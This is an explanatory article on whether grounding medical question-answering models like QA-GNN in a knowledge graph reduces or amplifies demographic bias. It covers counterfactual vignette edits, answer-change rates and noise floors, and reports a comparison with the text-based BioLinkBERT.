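# Does grounding a medical question-answering model in a knowledge graph reduce or amplify demographic bias?

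## What is a graph-grounded medical question-answering model, and what counts as demographic bias in it?

A medical question-answering model takes a question about medicine, often with a short description of a patient, and returns an answer. A text-based model uses only the words of the question and what it learned in training. A graph-grounded model also uses a knowledge graph, a curated network of facts about diseases, drugs and how the body works. Grounding in general means giving a language model facts from an outside source to use when it answers.

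Developers added graphs mainly to improve accuracy, but a graph may also affect fairness. A medical model's answers can change with the patient's sex, ethnicity, sexual orientation or name, even when these are medically irrelevant. Because a graph supplies medical facts, it might reduce this variation, but it could also have no effect or increase it.

### From a question to an answer

Models of both kinds can be built around a transformer encoder, a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Over a series of layers, the encoder updates each list using the lists of all the other tokens, so "discharge" gets different numbers in a sentence about a wound than in one about going home from hospital. Developers train an encoder by hiding words in a large body of text and having the network predict them. This training gives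 it a good deal of medical knowledge, along with whatever other associations the text contains.

In a multiple-choice exam, the model scores the options one at a time. It joins the question and one option into a single text, an encoder turns that text into a list of numbers, and a second, small network turns the list into a score. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, write this kind of computation as f_head(f_enc(x)), where x is the text, f_enc is the encoder and f_head is the scoring network. The model chooses the option with the highest score. Every word of the question can therefore change every score, even if only slightly, and one extra word may change the answer when two options have nearly equal scores.

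Much of the research uses MedQA, a dataset of medical board exam questions in three languages, introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). The English part, MedQA-USMLE, has 12,723 questions from real and mock versions of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, with 1,273 set aside for testing. Each question has four options and one right answer. Some ask for a single fact, while others open with a vignette, a short description of a patient, and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment. In one published sample, a 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture grows nothing. The right answer is chlamydia, and the wrong options include lupus and tuberculosis.

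The best system that Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The exam no longer separates the strongest models. The top score on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard was 96.52% in April 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new releases.

### What the graph adds

A knowledge graph consists of nodes, which stand for entities such as diseases and drugs, and labelled edges, which stand for the relations between them. Two nodes and the edge between them make one fact:

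- metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes
- warfarin – interacts with – aspirin
- isotretinoin – is contraindicated in – pregnancy

*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, a graph merged from 20 sources, with 129,375 nodes and just over four million edges. The edges between drugs and diseases distinguish approved uses, off-label uses and contraindications. A program can also chain facts together, for example by following edges from autism through intermediate nodes to the drug risperidone.

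An encoder's medical knowledge is spread across millions of numerical weights, so nobody can look up or correct an individual fact, whereas each fact in a graph is explicit. Yasunaga and colleagues describe the two sources as complementary because language models have broad coverage but do poorly at structured reasoning, such as handling "not" in a question, while graphs suit structured reasoning but have gaps and errors. Their system, QA-GNN, passes information between an encoder and a small medical graph of 9,958 nodes before it scores an option. On MedQA-USMLE it reached 38.0% accuracy, against 37.2% for the same encoder without the graph. That is a gain of about ten questions out of 1,273, so the graph adds little accuracy on this exam.

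### Changing one detail about the patient

To find out whether a model's answers depend on who the patient is, researchers run a counterfactual test. They take one vignette, change a single attribute of the patient, leave the symptoms and test results alone, and compare the model's two answers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) writes the edit as x_ij = x_i ⊕ c_j, where x_ij is the new input, x_i is the original vignette, and c_j is the phrase added to it. Researchers can run a model on both versions, but they can't observe how a doctor would have treated the same person had that person belonged to another group.

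Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, applied the test to a graph-grounded model and a text-based one. They first removed every word that revealed the patient's gender, which gave a neutral version of each vignette, and then added attributes to it. One of their vignettes concerns a young person who has started a new job, feels very stressed and sees a psychiatrist about anxiety. Three of its versions begin like this:

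| Version | Opening words |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A 23-year-old patient presents to a psychiatrist … |
| With ethnicity | A 23-year-old Black patient presents to a psychiatrist … |
| With a name | A 23-year-old patient named Tom presents to a psychiatrist … |

The exam question and its four options stay the same in all three versions, so if the model picks different options for the neutral patient and for Tom, the edit caused the difference.

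This works only if the edit is clean, and sometimes it is not. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a fixed sentence about a patient of a given race and sex in front of 150 MedQA questions, so one vignette about a 25-year-old woman with double vision opened by describing a 45-year-old white male. The model's answer changed, but that tells us little about the effect of race or sex, because the text now described two people. Purkayastha and colleagues call the procedure a stress test, not a clean causal intervention.

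### Attributes that should change the answer

A good doctor takes into account who the patient is. Pregnancy rules out some drugs, and only patients with a prostate can have prostate cancer. Purkayastha and colleagues give the example of heparin, whose correct loading dose doubles from 1,500 to 3,000 units when a patient's weight doubles from 50 to 100 kilograms. A model that recommended the same dose at both weights would give stable answers, but at least one would be wrong.

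The counterfactual test therefore concerns only irrelevant attributes, meaning demographic details that experts judge should not affect the answer to the vignette. Whether an attribute is relevant depends on the question. For example, sex is irrelevant to most questions about a broken wrist but central to many about abdominal pain. Shaier and colleagues had two medical experts confirm that the answers to their 100 vignettes did not depend on the patient's demographics, and the validity of their test depends on that judgement. If the experts mistakenly approved a vignette where ethnicity does affect the probability of a disease, a change in the model's answer that looks like bias may be medically correct.

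### Counting changed answers

The answer-change rate is the share of questions whose answer changes when an irrelevant attribute is added. For N questions and an attribute c,

answer-change rate = (number of questions where the answer to x_i ⊕ c differs from the answer to x_i) ÷ N.

A model shows demographic sensitivity if its answers depend on irrelevant demographic attributes. The usual measure of this is the answer-change rate. Accuracy change is a separate measure, equal to the share of right answers with the attribute minus the share without it. The two measures can differ widely, as an invented four-question exam shows.

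| Question | Right answer | Model, neutral patient | Model, attribute added | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | no change |
| 2 | B | B | C | right to wrong |
| 3 | C | D | C | wrong to right |
| 4 | D | A | B | wrong to wrong |

The model gets two out of four questions right either way, so its accuracy change is zero, but its answer-change rate is 75%. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between correct answers gained and lost, so it misses switches from one wrong answer to another. This matters most for weak models, which have many wrong answers to switch between, but it also affects strong ones. MedGemma 27B, the most accurate of the six models that Purkayastha and colleagues tested, got 87.1% of questions right and had an answer-change rate of 16.0%.

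Comparing rates across studies requires care because the unit counted varies. Purkayastha and colleagues report 1,097 changed answers in 5,400 comparisons across six models, or 20.3%. Their six per-model rates average 36%, however, and since each model had the same number of comparisons, the two figures cannot be the same measure. For instance, counting a question as changed when any one of six edits alters its answer gives a higher rate than counting each comparison separately.

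The answer-change rate also misses changes in confidence or reasoning that leave the answer the same. A model may drop from 95% to 85% confidence in an option and still choose it. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns and compared GPT-4.1's explanations. They were mostly similar, but in some cases the model cited different risk factors or ranked the possible diagnoses differently while reaching the same final diagnosis.

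### The noise floor

Language models can change their answers after almost any edit. The noise floor is the rate at which answers change after a harmless rewording that carries no demographic information. Shaier and colleagues measured it by replacing "patient" with "person" in the first sentence. Only a rate above this floor is evidence that the demographic attribute itself matters.

A model can change many of its answers when a question is merely reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA vignettes, after filtering out those where gender was clinically relevant. A model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers, which would have looked like strong evidence of sensitivity to gender if they had not also tested a paraphrase. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1%, a difference well within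 chance. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

The size of the edit also affects how often answers change. On one set of triage questions, Yang and colleagues found that 6% of answers changed when 5% of the tokens were paraphrased, and 14% when 60% were. Adding "Black" to a vignette inserts one word, while making the patient female alters every pronoun, so a fair floor for the second edit needs a larger rewording. A paraphrase may also slightly change the vignette's meaning, which would raise the floor and hide small real effects.

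### When sensitivity becomes bias

Demographic bias is demographic sensitivity that systematically treats one group differently or worse. A model is sensitive but not biased in this narrower sense if its answers vary at random whenever a question mentions an ethnicity, and the variation is the same for every group and has no consistent direction.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of bias with a clear direction. The researchers ran 1,152 vignettes through ten model configurations, keeping the clinical text identical within each matched pair. In clear-cut cases of anorexia, the models nearly always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. Random changes in diagnosis would produce odds ratios near one, but in ambiguous cases the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were about six times as high for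 Black patients as for White patients with the same symptoms, and more than nine times as high for Latine patients.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the distinction should count. Shaier and colleagues regard any unjustified change in the answer, in either direction, as a problem because a patient's treatment should not depend on an irrelevant detail. Purkayastha and colleagues are more cautious and treat a changed answer as a reason for further review. Both positions seem defensible, but the first is about the individual patient, while the second is about whether a changed answer is a mistake at all.

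### Why one might expect a graph to help

Grounding reduces demographic sensitivity if a model's answer-change rate is lower with the graph than without it, and amplifies it if the rate is higher. Both versions must use the same encoder, be trained in the same way and be tested on the same vignettes. The comparison must also account for the noise floor. If the rate falls from 12% to 8% while the floor falls from 6% to 2%, the graph has made the model steadier in general, but the rate is still six percentage points above the floor.

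Grounding a model in a knowledge graph might reduce demographic bias because the graph condenses medical knowledge and leaves out most information about patients. Ordinary medical text often describes patients, and an encoder may learn to associate "Black" or "bisexual" with whatever conditions tend to appear near those words. PrimeKG, a knowledge graph, has ten types of node: biological processes, proteins, diseases, phenotypes (observable signs of disease), anatomy, molecular functions, drugs, cellular components, pathways and environmental exposures. None of them represents a patient's sex, ethnicity, sexual orientation or name. Shaier and colleagues note that the graph in QA-GNN also has no representation of demographics, and they expected the graph-grounded model to be the less susceptible of the two.

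On this view, the word "Black", if added to the vignette about the anxious 23-year-old, should match nothing in the graph. The facts about anxiety and its treatment would then contribute the same amount to each option's score as before. The more the answer depends on those facts, the less the added word can change it. But the encoder still processes the whole vignette, including the added word, so the argument is weaker when the graph contributes less to the final score.

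## How does QA-GNN use its graph, and where can demographics enter?

For each answer option, QA-GNN runs two connected computations. An encoder processes the text, as in a text-based model, and a graph neural network processes a small part of the knowledge graph. This network updates each node's representation with information passed along edges from neighbouring nodes.

In QA-GNN, adding an irrelevant word such as "Black" to the vignette generally changes the graph computation, even if no node matches the word, because the model turns the question itself into a node and connects it to the others. The case for grounding depends on that computation staying the same.

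### The medical graph

Yasunaga and colleagues built the graph for MedQA from the drug database DrugBank and the Disease Database portion of the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies. The graph is small and sparse, with 9,958 nodes and 44,561 edges, or about 4.5 edges per node. PrimeKG has more than 30 edges per node.

Every node starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its name. The embeddings come from SapBERT, a biomedical encoder trained on the UMLS vocabulary, which, as Shaier and colleagues note, contains synonyms from more than 150 sources. The embedding for "anxiety" depends only on that name, so it is the same for every patient. In the MedQA version of QA-GNN, SapBERT also encodes the question, and that encoding depends on every word of the vignette.

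### From words to a subgraph

QA-GNN begins with entity linking, which matches words in the question and the answer option to nodes in the graph. For the 23-year-old who sees a psychiatrist about anxiety, one option might be buspirone, an anxiety drug. Linking might then match "anxiety" in the question and "buspirone" in the option. Yasunaga and colleagues call all the matched nodes topic entities.

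The model then retrieves a subgraph, the part of the knowledge graph it will use for this question and option. The subgraph contains the topic entities and the nodes in the middle of two-hop (two-edge) paths between them. Another drug that treats anxiety and interacts with buspirone would be included, because it connects the two. Each option has its own topic entities, so a question with four options usually has four different subgraphs.

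If no node matches "Black", these steps give the same result as for the neutral patient, because the topic entities and the paths between them are the same.

The released code expects subgraphs to be extracted in advance. According to the README by Yasunaga and colleagues, the model needs one kind of file with the questions and another with the subgraph for each question. Anyone who edits the vignettes should therefore rerun the extraction, because with the old subgraph files a demographic word could not add a node, even if the graph contained a match for it.

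### The question as a node

QA-GNN next adds a context node, z, which stands for the full text of the question and the option. Its starting numbers are the encoder's output:

z_LM = f_enc(text(z)).

The model connects the context node to every topic entity, using one edge type for entities in the question and another for entities in the answer option. The network can therefore distinguish a patient's symptom from a proposed treatment.

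Yasunaga and colleagues describe earlier systems as treating the text and the graph as separate inputs. If the two are fully separate, a word that matches no node cannot affect the graph computation. Yasunaga's team connected them so that the wording of a question, such as a "not", could influence which facts the model uses. But the connection also lets irrelevant words affect the graph computation. Adding "Black" to the vignette changes z_LM, if only slightly, so the graph computation starts from different numbers even though the subgraph is the same.

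### Relevance scores and pruning

Many retrieved nodes have little to do with the question. In one example from the paper, the subgraph includes "holiday" and "river bank", which are off-topic, and "human" and "place", which are too general to help. QA-GNN therefore gives each node v a relevance score, a language-model estimate of how much the node matters to the question:

ρ_v = f_head(f_enc([text(z); text(v)])).

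For each node in the subgraph, QA-GNN appends the node's name to the text of the question and answer option, and a language model computes the probability of that name.

The added word is part of text(z), so it can change every relevance score. Suppose the subgraph contains hypertension, and the language model has learned from medical text that "hypertension" often appears near "Black". Adding "Black" to the vignette could then raise the score for hypertension, even though this patient came in about anxiety. The facts in the graph would be the same, but the model would weight them differently.

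The scores help set the strength of the messages between nodes and determine which nodes the model keeps. QA-GNN prunes each subgraph to the 200 nodes with the highest scores, so a small change in the scores can swap the 200th node for the 201st. An added word can therefore change the subgraph even if it matches nothing in it.

Pruning affects only subgraphs with more than 200 nodes. On CommonsenseQA, a dataset of questions about everyday knowledge, subgraphs averaged 90 nodes for questions with ten or fewer entities and 160 for questions with more. Most subgraphs in the first group must therefore have been below the limit. Medical vignettes are long and mention many entities, but the medical graph has few edges, so it is hard to guess how often MedQA subgraphs exceed the limit.

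Whether the MedQA version uses relevance scores is also unconfirmed. The paper describes scoring and pruning as steps for every question, but Yasunaga and colleagues tested the benefit of the scores only on CommonsenseQA, and the README does not mention them. The score also requires a model that assigns probabilities to words, whereas SapBERT was trained to recognise different names for the same concept, so a different model might have to supply the scores. If the MedQA version leaves them out, the added word cannot have an effect through scoring or pruning, but it can still have one through the context node.

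### Five rounds of messages

The graph neural network has five layers. In each layer, every node t receives messages from its neighbours and updates its representation h_t:

new h_t = f_n(Σ α_st · m_st) + h_t.

The sum runs over the neighbours s of node t and t itself. m_st is the message from s to t, α_st is the attention weight that sets the message's strength, and f_n is a small network that processes the total. Adding the old h_t at the end retains the node's earlier information.

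A message depends on the sender's current representation, on the sender's type and on the relation between the two nodes. A drug can therefore send one message to a disease it treats and a different one to a disease in which it is contraindicated. The attention weight comes from a comparison of the two nodes:

γ_st = (q_s · k_t) ÷ √D, and α_st = exp(γ_st) ÷ Σ exp(γ_st′).

q_s and k_t are lists of numbers that the network computes from each node's representation, type and relevance score; k_t also includes the relation. D, the length of each node's representation, is 200. The sum in the second formula runs over the nodes t′ to which s sends a message, including s itself, so each sender divides a total weight of one among its recipients. If the context node gives more weight to "anxiety", it must give less to at least one other recipient.

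Under these formulas, the context node sends its message to the topic entities in the first layer, and the topic entities pass information to the nodes that connect them in the second. So after two of the five layers, almost any node in the subgraph may have received information that depends on "Black". Over all five layers, information can leave the context node, travel three edges through the graph and return, which is how Yasunaga and colleagues explain why five layers worked best.

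QA-GNN uses a graph neural network because this kind of network suits questions that combine several facts. A pilot study trained QA-GNN on logical queries over a general knowledge graph, such as one for the presidents of European countries that have not hosted the World Cup. QA-GNN scored 40 on a measure of whether the right answer is among the top three, compared with 15 for a language model alone.

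One of their examples shows that a word can change the answer without matching a node. The question asks what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, and QA-GNN correctly answers "art supply". By the last layer, the context node gives a high weight to "round brush" and a low one to "hair". When the researchers delete "not", both entities are still in the question, but the context node now gives "hair" a high weight, and the answer becomes "hair brush". RoBERTa, a text-based model, answers "hair brush" both times.

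This is a single example picked by the researchers, and it does not involve demographics, but the grounded model reacted to a word that did not change the text-based model's answer. QA-GNN also did better overall on CommonsenseQA questions with a negation, answering 58.8% correctly compared with RoBERTa's 54.2%. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers cut the edges between the context node and the graph. This sensitivity helps with negation, but the architecture does not limit it to words that should affect the answer.

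### The final score

After the last layer, the model has three lists of numbers for each option. One is z_LM, the encoder's output, which has bypassed the graph. The second is z_GNN, the context node's representation after five rounds of messages, and the third is g, which pools the representations of all the other nodes. A small network, written MLP, combines them into a score, and the score gives the probability that option a is the answer to question q:

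p(a | q) ∝ exp(MLP(z_LM, z_GNN, g)).

The added word can change all three: z_LM directly, z_GNN because the context node starts from z_LM, and g through the messages and their weights.

A demographic word such as "Black" changes the answer only if it affects the options' scores differently. If it lowered all four scores by the same amount, the model would make the same choice with the same probabilities. But the encoder processes the question together with each option in turn, so there is no reason to expect equal effects.

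Training does not directly discourage such effects either. Yasunaga and colleagues train the encoder and the graph neural network together, with an objective that rewards only a high probability for the right answer. It includes no penalty for scores that change when a demographic word appears, so the model would learn to ignore the word only if that helped it answer the training questions.

### Can a demographic word match a node?

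So far the example has assumed that "Black" matches nothing. Shaier and colleagues indicate that the graph has no node for ethnicity, but it may still have nodes whose names contain a demographic word or a patient's name. If the linking program accepts partial matches, "Black" might match a disease such as black lung, and a patient named Alexander might match Alexander disease, a rare disorder of the nervous system. These mistaken matches would bring irrelevant medical facts into the subgraph.

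No one has checked whether this ever happens. The paper says only that QA-GNN follows earlier work in linking entities. The README points to the medical graph and to the scripts that processed the MedQA questions, but it does not list the nodes or the words that match them. A direct check would be to run the linking program on the neutral and edited vignettes and compare the topic entities. Until someone does this, it is an assumption that "Black", "bisexual" and "Tom" match no nodes.

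The following table separates the two cases. It is inferred from the architecture and assumes that the researchers extract a new subgraph for each edited vignette.

| Part of the model | No node matches the added word | A node matches the added word |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | no effect | adds a topic entity |
| Two-hop subgraph | no effect | may add connecting nodes |
| Encoder output | changes | changes |
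| Context node | starts from different numbers | also gains an edge |
| Relevance scores, if used | can change | can change, and new nodes get scores |
| Pruning, if used | can keep different nodes | more nodes compete for 200 places |

A match could have a large effect because it may favour one option. Suppose "Black" did match a lung disease, and one of the four options was a drug that shared a neighbour with that disease in the graph. The two-hop search would then add that neighbour to the drug's subgraph but not to the others. In all four subgraphs, the context node would also divide its attention among one more node, leaving less for "anxiety".

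### How a graph without demographics can change the outcome

Even if the graph computation ignored the added word, the graph could still affect whether the answer changes. Suppose, in a simplified case with two options, A and B, that each option's score is the sum of a text score and a graph score. The text margin is A's text score minus B's, and the graph margin is A's graph score minus B's. The text-based model chooses A if the text margin is above zero, and the grounded model chooses A if the sum of the two margins is above zero.

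Suppose the text margin is 0.4 for the neutral patient. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, the text-based model gives A about 1.5 times the probability of B. The added word lowers the text margin but doesn't change the graph margin.

| Effect of the word | Patient | Text margin | Text-based model | Graph margin | Sum | Grounded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
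| −0.3 | Neutral | 0.4 | A | −0.2 | 0.2 | A |
| −0.3 | Word added | 0.1 | A | −0.2 | −0.1 | B |
| −0.6 | Neutral | 0.4 | A | +0.6 | 1.0 | A |
| −0.6 | Word added | −0.2 | B | +0.6 | 0.4 | A |

If the word lowers the margin by 0.3, the text-based model still answers A. The grounded model switches to B, because the graph slightly favours B and has already reduced the margin for A to 0.2. If the word lowers the margin by 0.6, the text-based model switches to B, but the grounded model still answers A if the graph favours A by 0.6.

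A graph with no demographic information can therefore lower or raise the answer-change rate. If the text favours option A, a graph that also supports A makes the answer less likely to change, while one that brings A and B close to a tie makes a change more likely. If the graph favours B strongly enough, the grounded model chooses B from the start, and a word that counts against A doesn't change its answer. The effect over a whole exam depends on how often each case occurs, which nobody can work out from the graph's content alone.

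The graph can stabilise the answer even if its facts are wrong. If B is the correct answer, a graph margin of 0.6 in favour of A makes the model consistently wrong. In the last two rows, the demographic word still lowers the text margin by 0.6, so the graph has not removed its influence. The larger total margin would also protect the answer against a harmless rewording, so a graph that works this way would probably lower both the noise floor and the answer-change rate.

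QA-GNN is more complicated than this. Its final network takes all three lists together and can make the influence of one depend on another, so there are no separate text and graph scores to add. The added word can also change the graph's contribution, because it enters the graph through the context node. Joint training gives the grounded model's encoder different weights from those of a text-based model that started with the same encoder, so the same word may have a larger or smaller effect on the text side. Each of these differences could raise or lower the answer-change rate.

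### Models that mix text and graph more deeply

In QA-GNN, the encoder finishes processing the text before the graph computation begins. The graph receives the question as a single list of numbers, and nothing from the graph goes back to the individual words. *GREASELM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that passes information both ways between the text and the graph. The model uses the same medical graph and retrieves subgraphs the same way as QA-GNN. It scored 38.5% accuracy on MedQA-USMLE, half a percentage point above QA-GNN.

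GreaseLM first runs the text through ordinary encoder layers, then runs fusion layers that each update the words and the graph side by side. An extra token at the start of the text gathers information from the words, and an extra node gathers information from the graph. At the end of each fusion layer, a small network mixes the information from this token and node and updates both. The other tokens and nodes receive the mixed information in the next layer.

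Zhang and colleagues compare GreaseLM and QA-GNN on a question that contains the word "unlikely". GreaseLM's attention to the node "bug" rises in the middle layers and then falls, which fits the word "unlikely", and the model answers correctly. QA-GNN's attention to "bug" increases over several layers, and it answers incorrectly.

GreaseLM's design could make it more or less sensitive to demographic words than QA-GNN. The word "Black" can influence the graph at every fusion layer instead of only at the start. GreaseLM's attention formula contains no relevance scores, but the word can still affect the graph through the extra node, which carries information from the text. Medical facts in the graph can also change the representations of words, including "Black", which they cannot do in QA-GNN. If those facts made the word less important to the answer, GreaseLM could be less sensitive to it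 than QA-GNN.

DRAGON, which Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining*, introduced, uses the same architecture as GreaseLM but combines text and graph earlier, during general training. GreaseLM first encounters the graph when it trains on exam questions. DRAGON has by then already trained on many pairs of a text passage and a matching subgraph, with two tasks. It predicts words that the researchers have hidden in the passage, and it predicts edges that they have removed from the subgraph. The training objective is the sum of the errors on both tasks:

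L = L_MLM + L_LinkPred.

The biomedical version starts from BioLinkBERT-Large, a text-based encoder. It trains on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and on a UMLS graph with 300,000 nodes and a million edges. That graph has about 30 times as many nodes as QA-GNN's. The biomedical version scored 47.5% on MedQA, compared with 44.6% for BioLinkBERT alone.

The second task, which QA-GNN's training lacks, gives DRAGON another way to learn demographic associations. To predict a missing edge, DRAGON can use the passage as well as the rest of the subgraph. If an abstract about Black patients accompanies a subgraph on kidney disease, the model may learn to use the word "Black" when judging how the subgraph's nodes are related. DRAGON can learn such a connection from 21 gigabytes of abstracts, while QA-GNN could learn it only from the exam questions in its training set. The same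 training might also teach DRAGON to rely more on medical relations and less on incidental words, so its architecture and training do not show whether it would be more sensitive to demographics than QA-GNN.

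## What did the direct comparison of QA-GNN and BioLinkBERT find?

Shaier and colleagues gave the same edited exam questions to QA-GNN, which uses a knowledge graph, and to BioLinkBERT, a text-based model, and counted the answers that changed. When they added a single irrelevant attribute, both models changed just under 8% of their answers on average. The models differed more when the edits involved names or combinations of attributes, but neither changed fewer answers in every case.

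The study came out in November 2023. A doctoral thesis by Shaier (2025), *Factual Knowledge-enhanced Question Answering in Dynamic Environments*, reprints it with all the results tables.

### BioLinkBERT

BioLinkBERT is an encoder trained on PubMed abstracts, which its developers linked wherever one paper cites another. During training, the encoder receives two passages at a time. These may be consecutive passages from one document, passages from two linked documents, or passages from two documents picked at random. The encoder is trained to predict hidden words and to identify which of these relations holds between the passages. This is meant to teach it connections between facts that appear in different papers.

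These links join documents, not diseases and drugs, and the model uses them only in training. BioLinkBERT counts as text-based because it answers exam questions without using a graph.

The team used the smaller of BioLinkBERT's two versions because it needs less computing power. According to Shaier, this version scores 40% on the MedQA-USMLE test set and QA-GNN scores 38%, so the two models are about equally accurate.

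Shaier describes QA-GNN as the best graph-grounded model for this exam and, as far as the team knew, the only one. But two higher-scoring graph-grounded models, GreaseLM and DRAGON, had appeared in 2022. Better text-based models also existed, but the team could not run many of them because they had billions of parameters.

### 167 versions of each vignette

The researchers started from the 100 MedQA vignettes that two medical experts had judged independent of the patient's demographics. A program replaced every word that revealed the patient's sex, including "wife" and "boyfriend", with a marker. It then replaced each marker with a word that fit each version of the vignette.

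The edits covered two sexes, three sexual orientations, names and five ethnic labels: White, Black, African-American, Hispanic and Asian. The team included both "Black" and "African-American" to see whether the models treated near-synonyms alike. It also combined sex with ethnicity, with sexual orientation, and with both ethnicity and a name. This produced 16,700 questions, or 167 versions of each vignette, 140 of which contain a name.

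The names came from *Q-Pain*, a dataset for measuring bias in answers about pain treatment. The team added names because they are never medically relevant and seldom appear in medical text. Ethnicity and sexual orientation do appear there, often because they matter to the case, so a model might have learned to link them to particular conditions. People without medical training might also mention any of these details when asking a system for advice, since they may not know which ones matter.

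To measure the noise floor, the researchers changed "patient" to "person" rather than adding a random word or place, because such words have associations of their own. "Africa", for instance, appears more often than "US" in text about sleeping sickness. Each model changed two of its 100 answers after the rewording, so the measured floor is 2%.

### One attribute at a time

The table shows the answer-change rate for each single attribute. One percentage point is one vignette.

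| Added attribute | QA-GNN | BioLinkBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 6% | 6% |
| Female | 7% | 6% |
| White | 6% | 6% |
| African-American | 9% | 8% |
| Black | 7% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 7% |
| Asian | 6% | 11% |
| Heterosexual | 9% | 6% |
| Bisexual | 7% | 6% |
| Homosexual | 15% | 14% |

These rates of changed answers average 7.8% for QA-GNN and 7.7% for BioLinkBERT. Every rate is at least three times the 2% floor, so both models seem to react more to demographic words than to a trivial rewording. The model with a graph was no steadier than the one without.

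For nine of the ten attributes, the models are within three percentage points of each other. The exception is "Asian", where BioLinkBERT changed 11% of its answers and QA-GNN changed 6%. The graph's apparent advantage disappears when the vignette also gives the patient's sex. BioLinkBERT then changed 6% of its answers for Asian men and 8% for Asian women, compared with 8% and 9% for QA-GNN. If BioLinkBERT had learned a strong association with the word "Asian", some of the effect should have remained, so much of the original gap may be due to chance.

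Both models changed about twice as many answers for "homosexual" as for "bisexual", and clearly more than for "heterosexual". This sensitivity starts to look like bias, because irrelevant information affects one group's answers more often than another's. The graph did not prevent this difference. The study reports whether the new answers were right or wrong but not which options the models switched to, so it can't show whether the changes favoured particular diagnoses or treatments.

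### The 15% and 23% figures

The paper's abstract says that irrelevant demographic information changed up to 15% of the graph-grounded model's answers and up to 23% of the text-based model's. Each figure is that model's highest rate, and the two come from different edits, so we can't conclude from them that the graph cut sensitivity by about a third.

When the vignette described a homosexual patient without giving a sex, QA-GNN changed 15% of its answers and BioLinkBERT changed 14%. When the patient was a homosexual man or a homosexual woman, BioLinkBERT changed 23% of its answers in both cases, while QA-GNN changed 11% for the man and 9% for the woman.

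| Added attributes | QA-GNN | BioLinkBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual man | 8% | 9% |
| Bisexual man | 6% | 9% |
| Homosexual man | 11% | 23% |
| Heterosexual woman | 10% | 8% |
| Bisexual woman | 8% | 13% |
| Homosexual woman | 9% | 23% |

QA-GNN was steadier in five of these six cases, and the largest gap between the two models in the study was 14 points, for homosexual women. These results are the best evidence here that a graph-grounded model can be less sensitive to demographics than a text-based one.

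The result is also hard to explain. Adding the patient's sex to "homosexual" raised BioLinkBERT's rate from 14% to 23%, but lowered QA-GNN's from 15% to 11% for men and 9% for women. BioLinkBERT may have learned associations from medical abstracts, which often mention homosexual patients in narrow contexts such as HIV research. But QA-GNN's encoder also learned from PubMed text, and nobody has tested whether the graph, a difference between the encoders or something else explains why its rate fell.

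The ranking of the models depends heavily on the edits for homosexual men and homosexual women. Across all 26 demographic edits without names, the average rate is 8.4% for QA-GNN and 9.0% for BioLinkBERT. Without those two edits, the average is 8.3% for QA-GNN and 7.8% for BioLinkBERT, which becomes the steadier model.

### Ethnicity and names

QA-GNN was generally more sensitive than BioLinkBERT when the researchers combined sex with ethnicity or gave the patient a name. The averages below weight each column of the original results equally.

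| Type of edit | QA-GNN, average | BioLinkBERT, average |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and ethnicity | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| Name only | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Sex, ethnicity and name | 11.0% | 9.8% |

QA-GNN changed a larger share of its answers than BioLinkBERT for nine of the ten combinations of sex and ethnicity. The exception was Black women, for whom both models changed 9%. The gap was widest for Black men, for whom QA-GNN changed 9% of its answers and BioLinkBERT 5%.

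Names made a larger difference. QA-GNN changed 10.5% of its answers for White, Black and Asian names and 12.6% for Hispanic names. BioLinkBERT changed 7.4% for White names, 6.0% for Black and Asian names, and 8.5% for Hispanic names. Each rate is an average over many names.

The name results go against the main reason for expecting a graph to help. No name should match a medical fact, yet QA-GNN was more sensitive to an Asian name (10.5%) than to the word "Asian" (6%). Its rates were identical for White, Black and Asian names, which suggests the presence of a name mattered more than the ethnic group it signalled. That would be demographic sensitivity without much bias between those groups. Mistaken matches between names and graph nodes could have contributed, since they would affect only QA-GNN, but the study doesn't report which nodes the names matched.

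When the vignette gave sex, ethnicity and a name, QA-GNN's highest rate was 15.0%, for African-American women, and BioLinkBERT's was 11.9%, for African-American men. QA-GNN had the higher rate for every combination except Asian men and Asian women.

In this part of the study, "Black" and "African-American" patients had the same names, so any difference in results between them comes from the label.

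| Patient with a name | QA-GNN | BioLinkBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | 11.5% | 9.8% |
| African-American man | 14.2% | 11.9% |
| Black woman | 11.5% | 10.3% |
| African-American woman | 15.0% | 11.5% |

Changing "Black" to "African-American" raised QA-GNN's rate for women by 3.5 points, more than most of the gaps between the two models in this study. If changing the label for the same group can shift the rate this much, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that either is fairer.

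### Right answers lost and gained

Both models answered 40% of the neutral vignettes correctly, so changes in their accuracy start from the same baseline. Demographic edits usually lowered QA-GNN's accuracy.

With "White" added, for example, QA-GNN changed six answers. Four went from right to wrong and two from one wrong option to another, so its accuracy fell to 36%. With "male" added, it also changed six answers, so the answer-change rate was the same, but three answers became right and only one became wrong, which raised accuracy to 42%.

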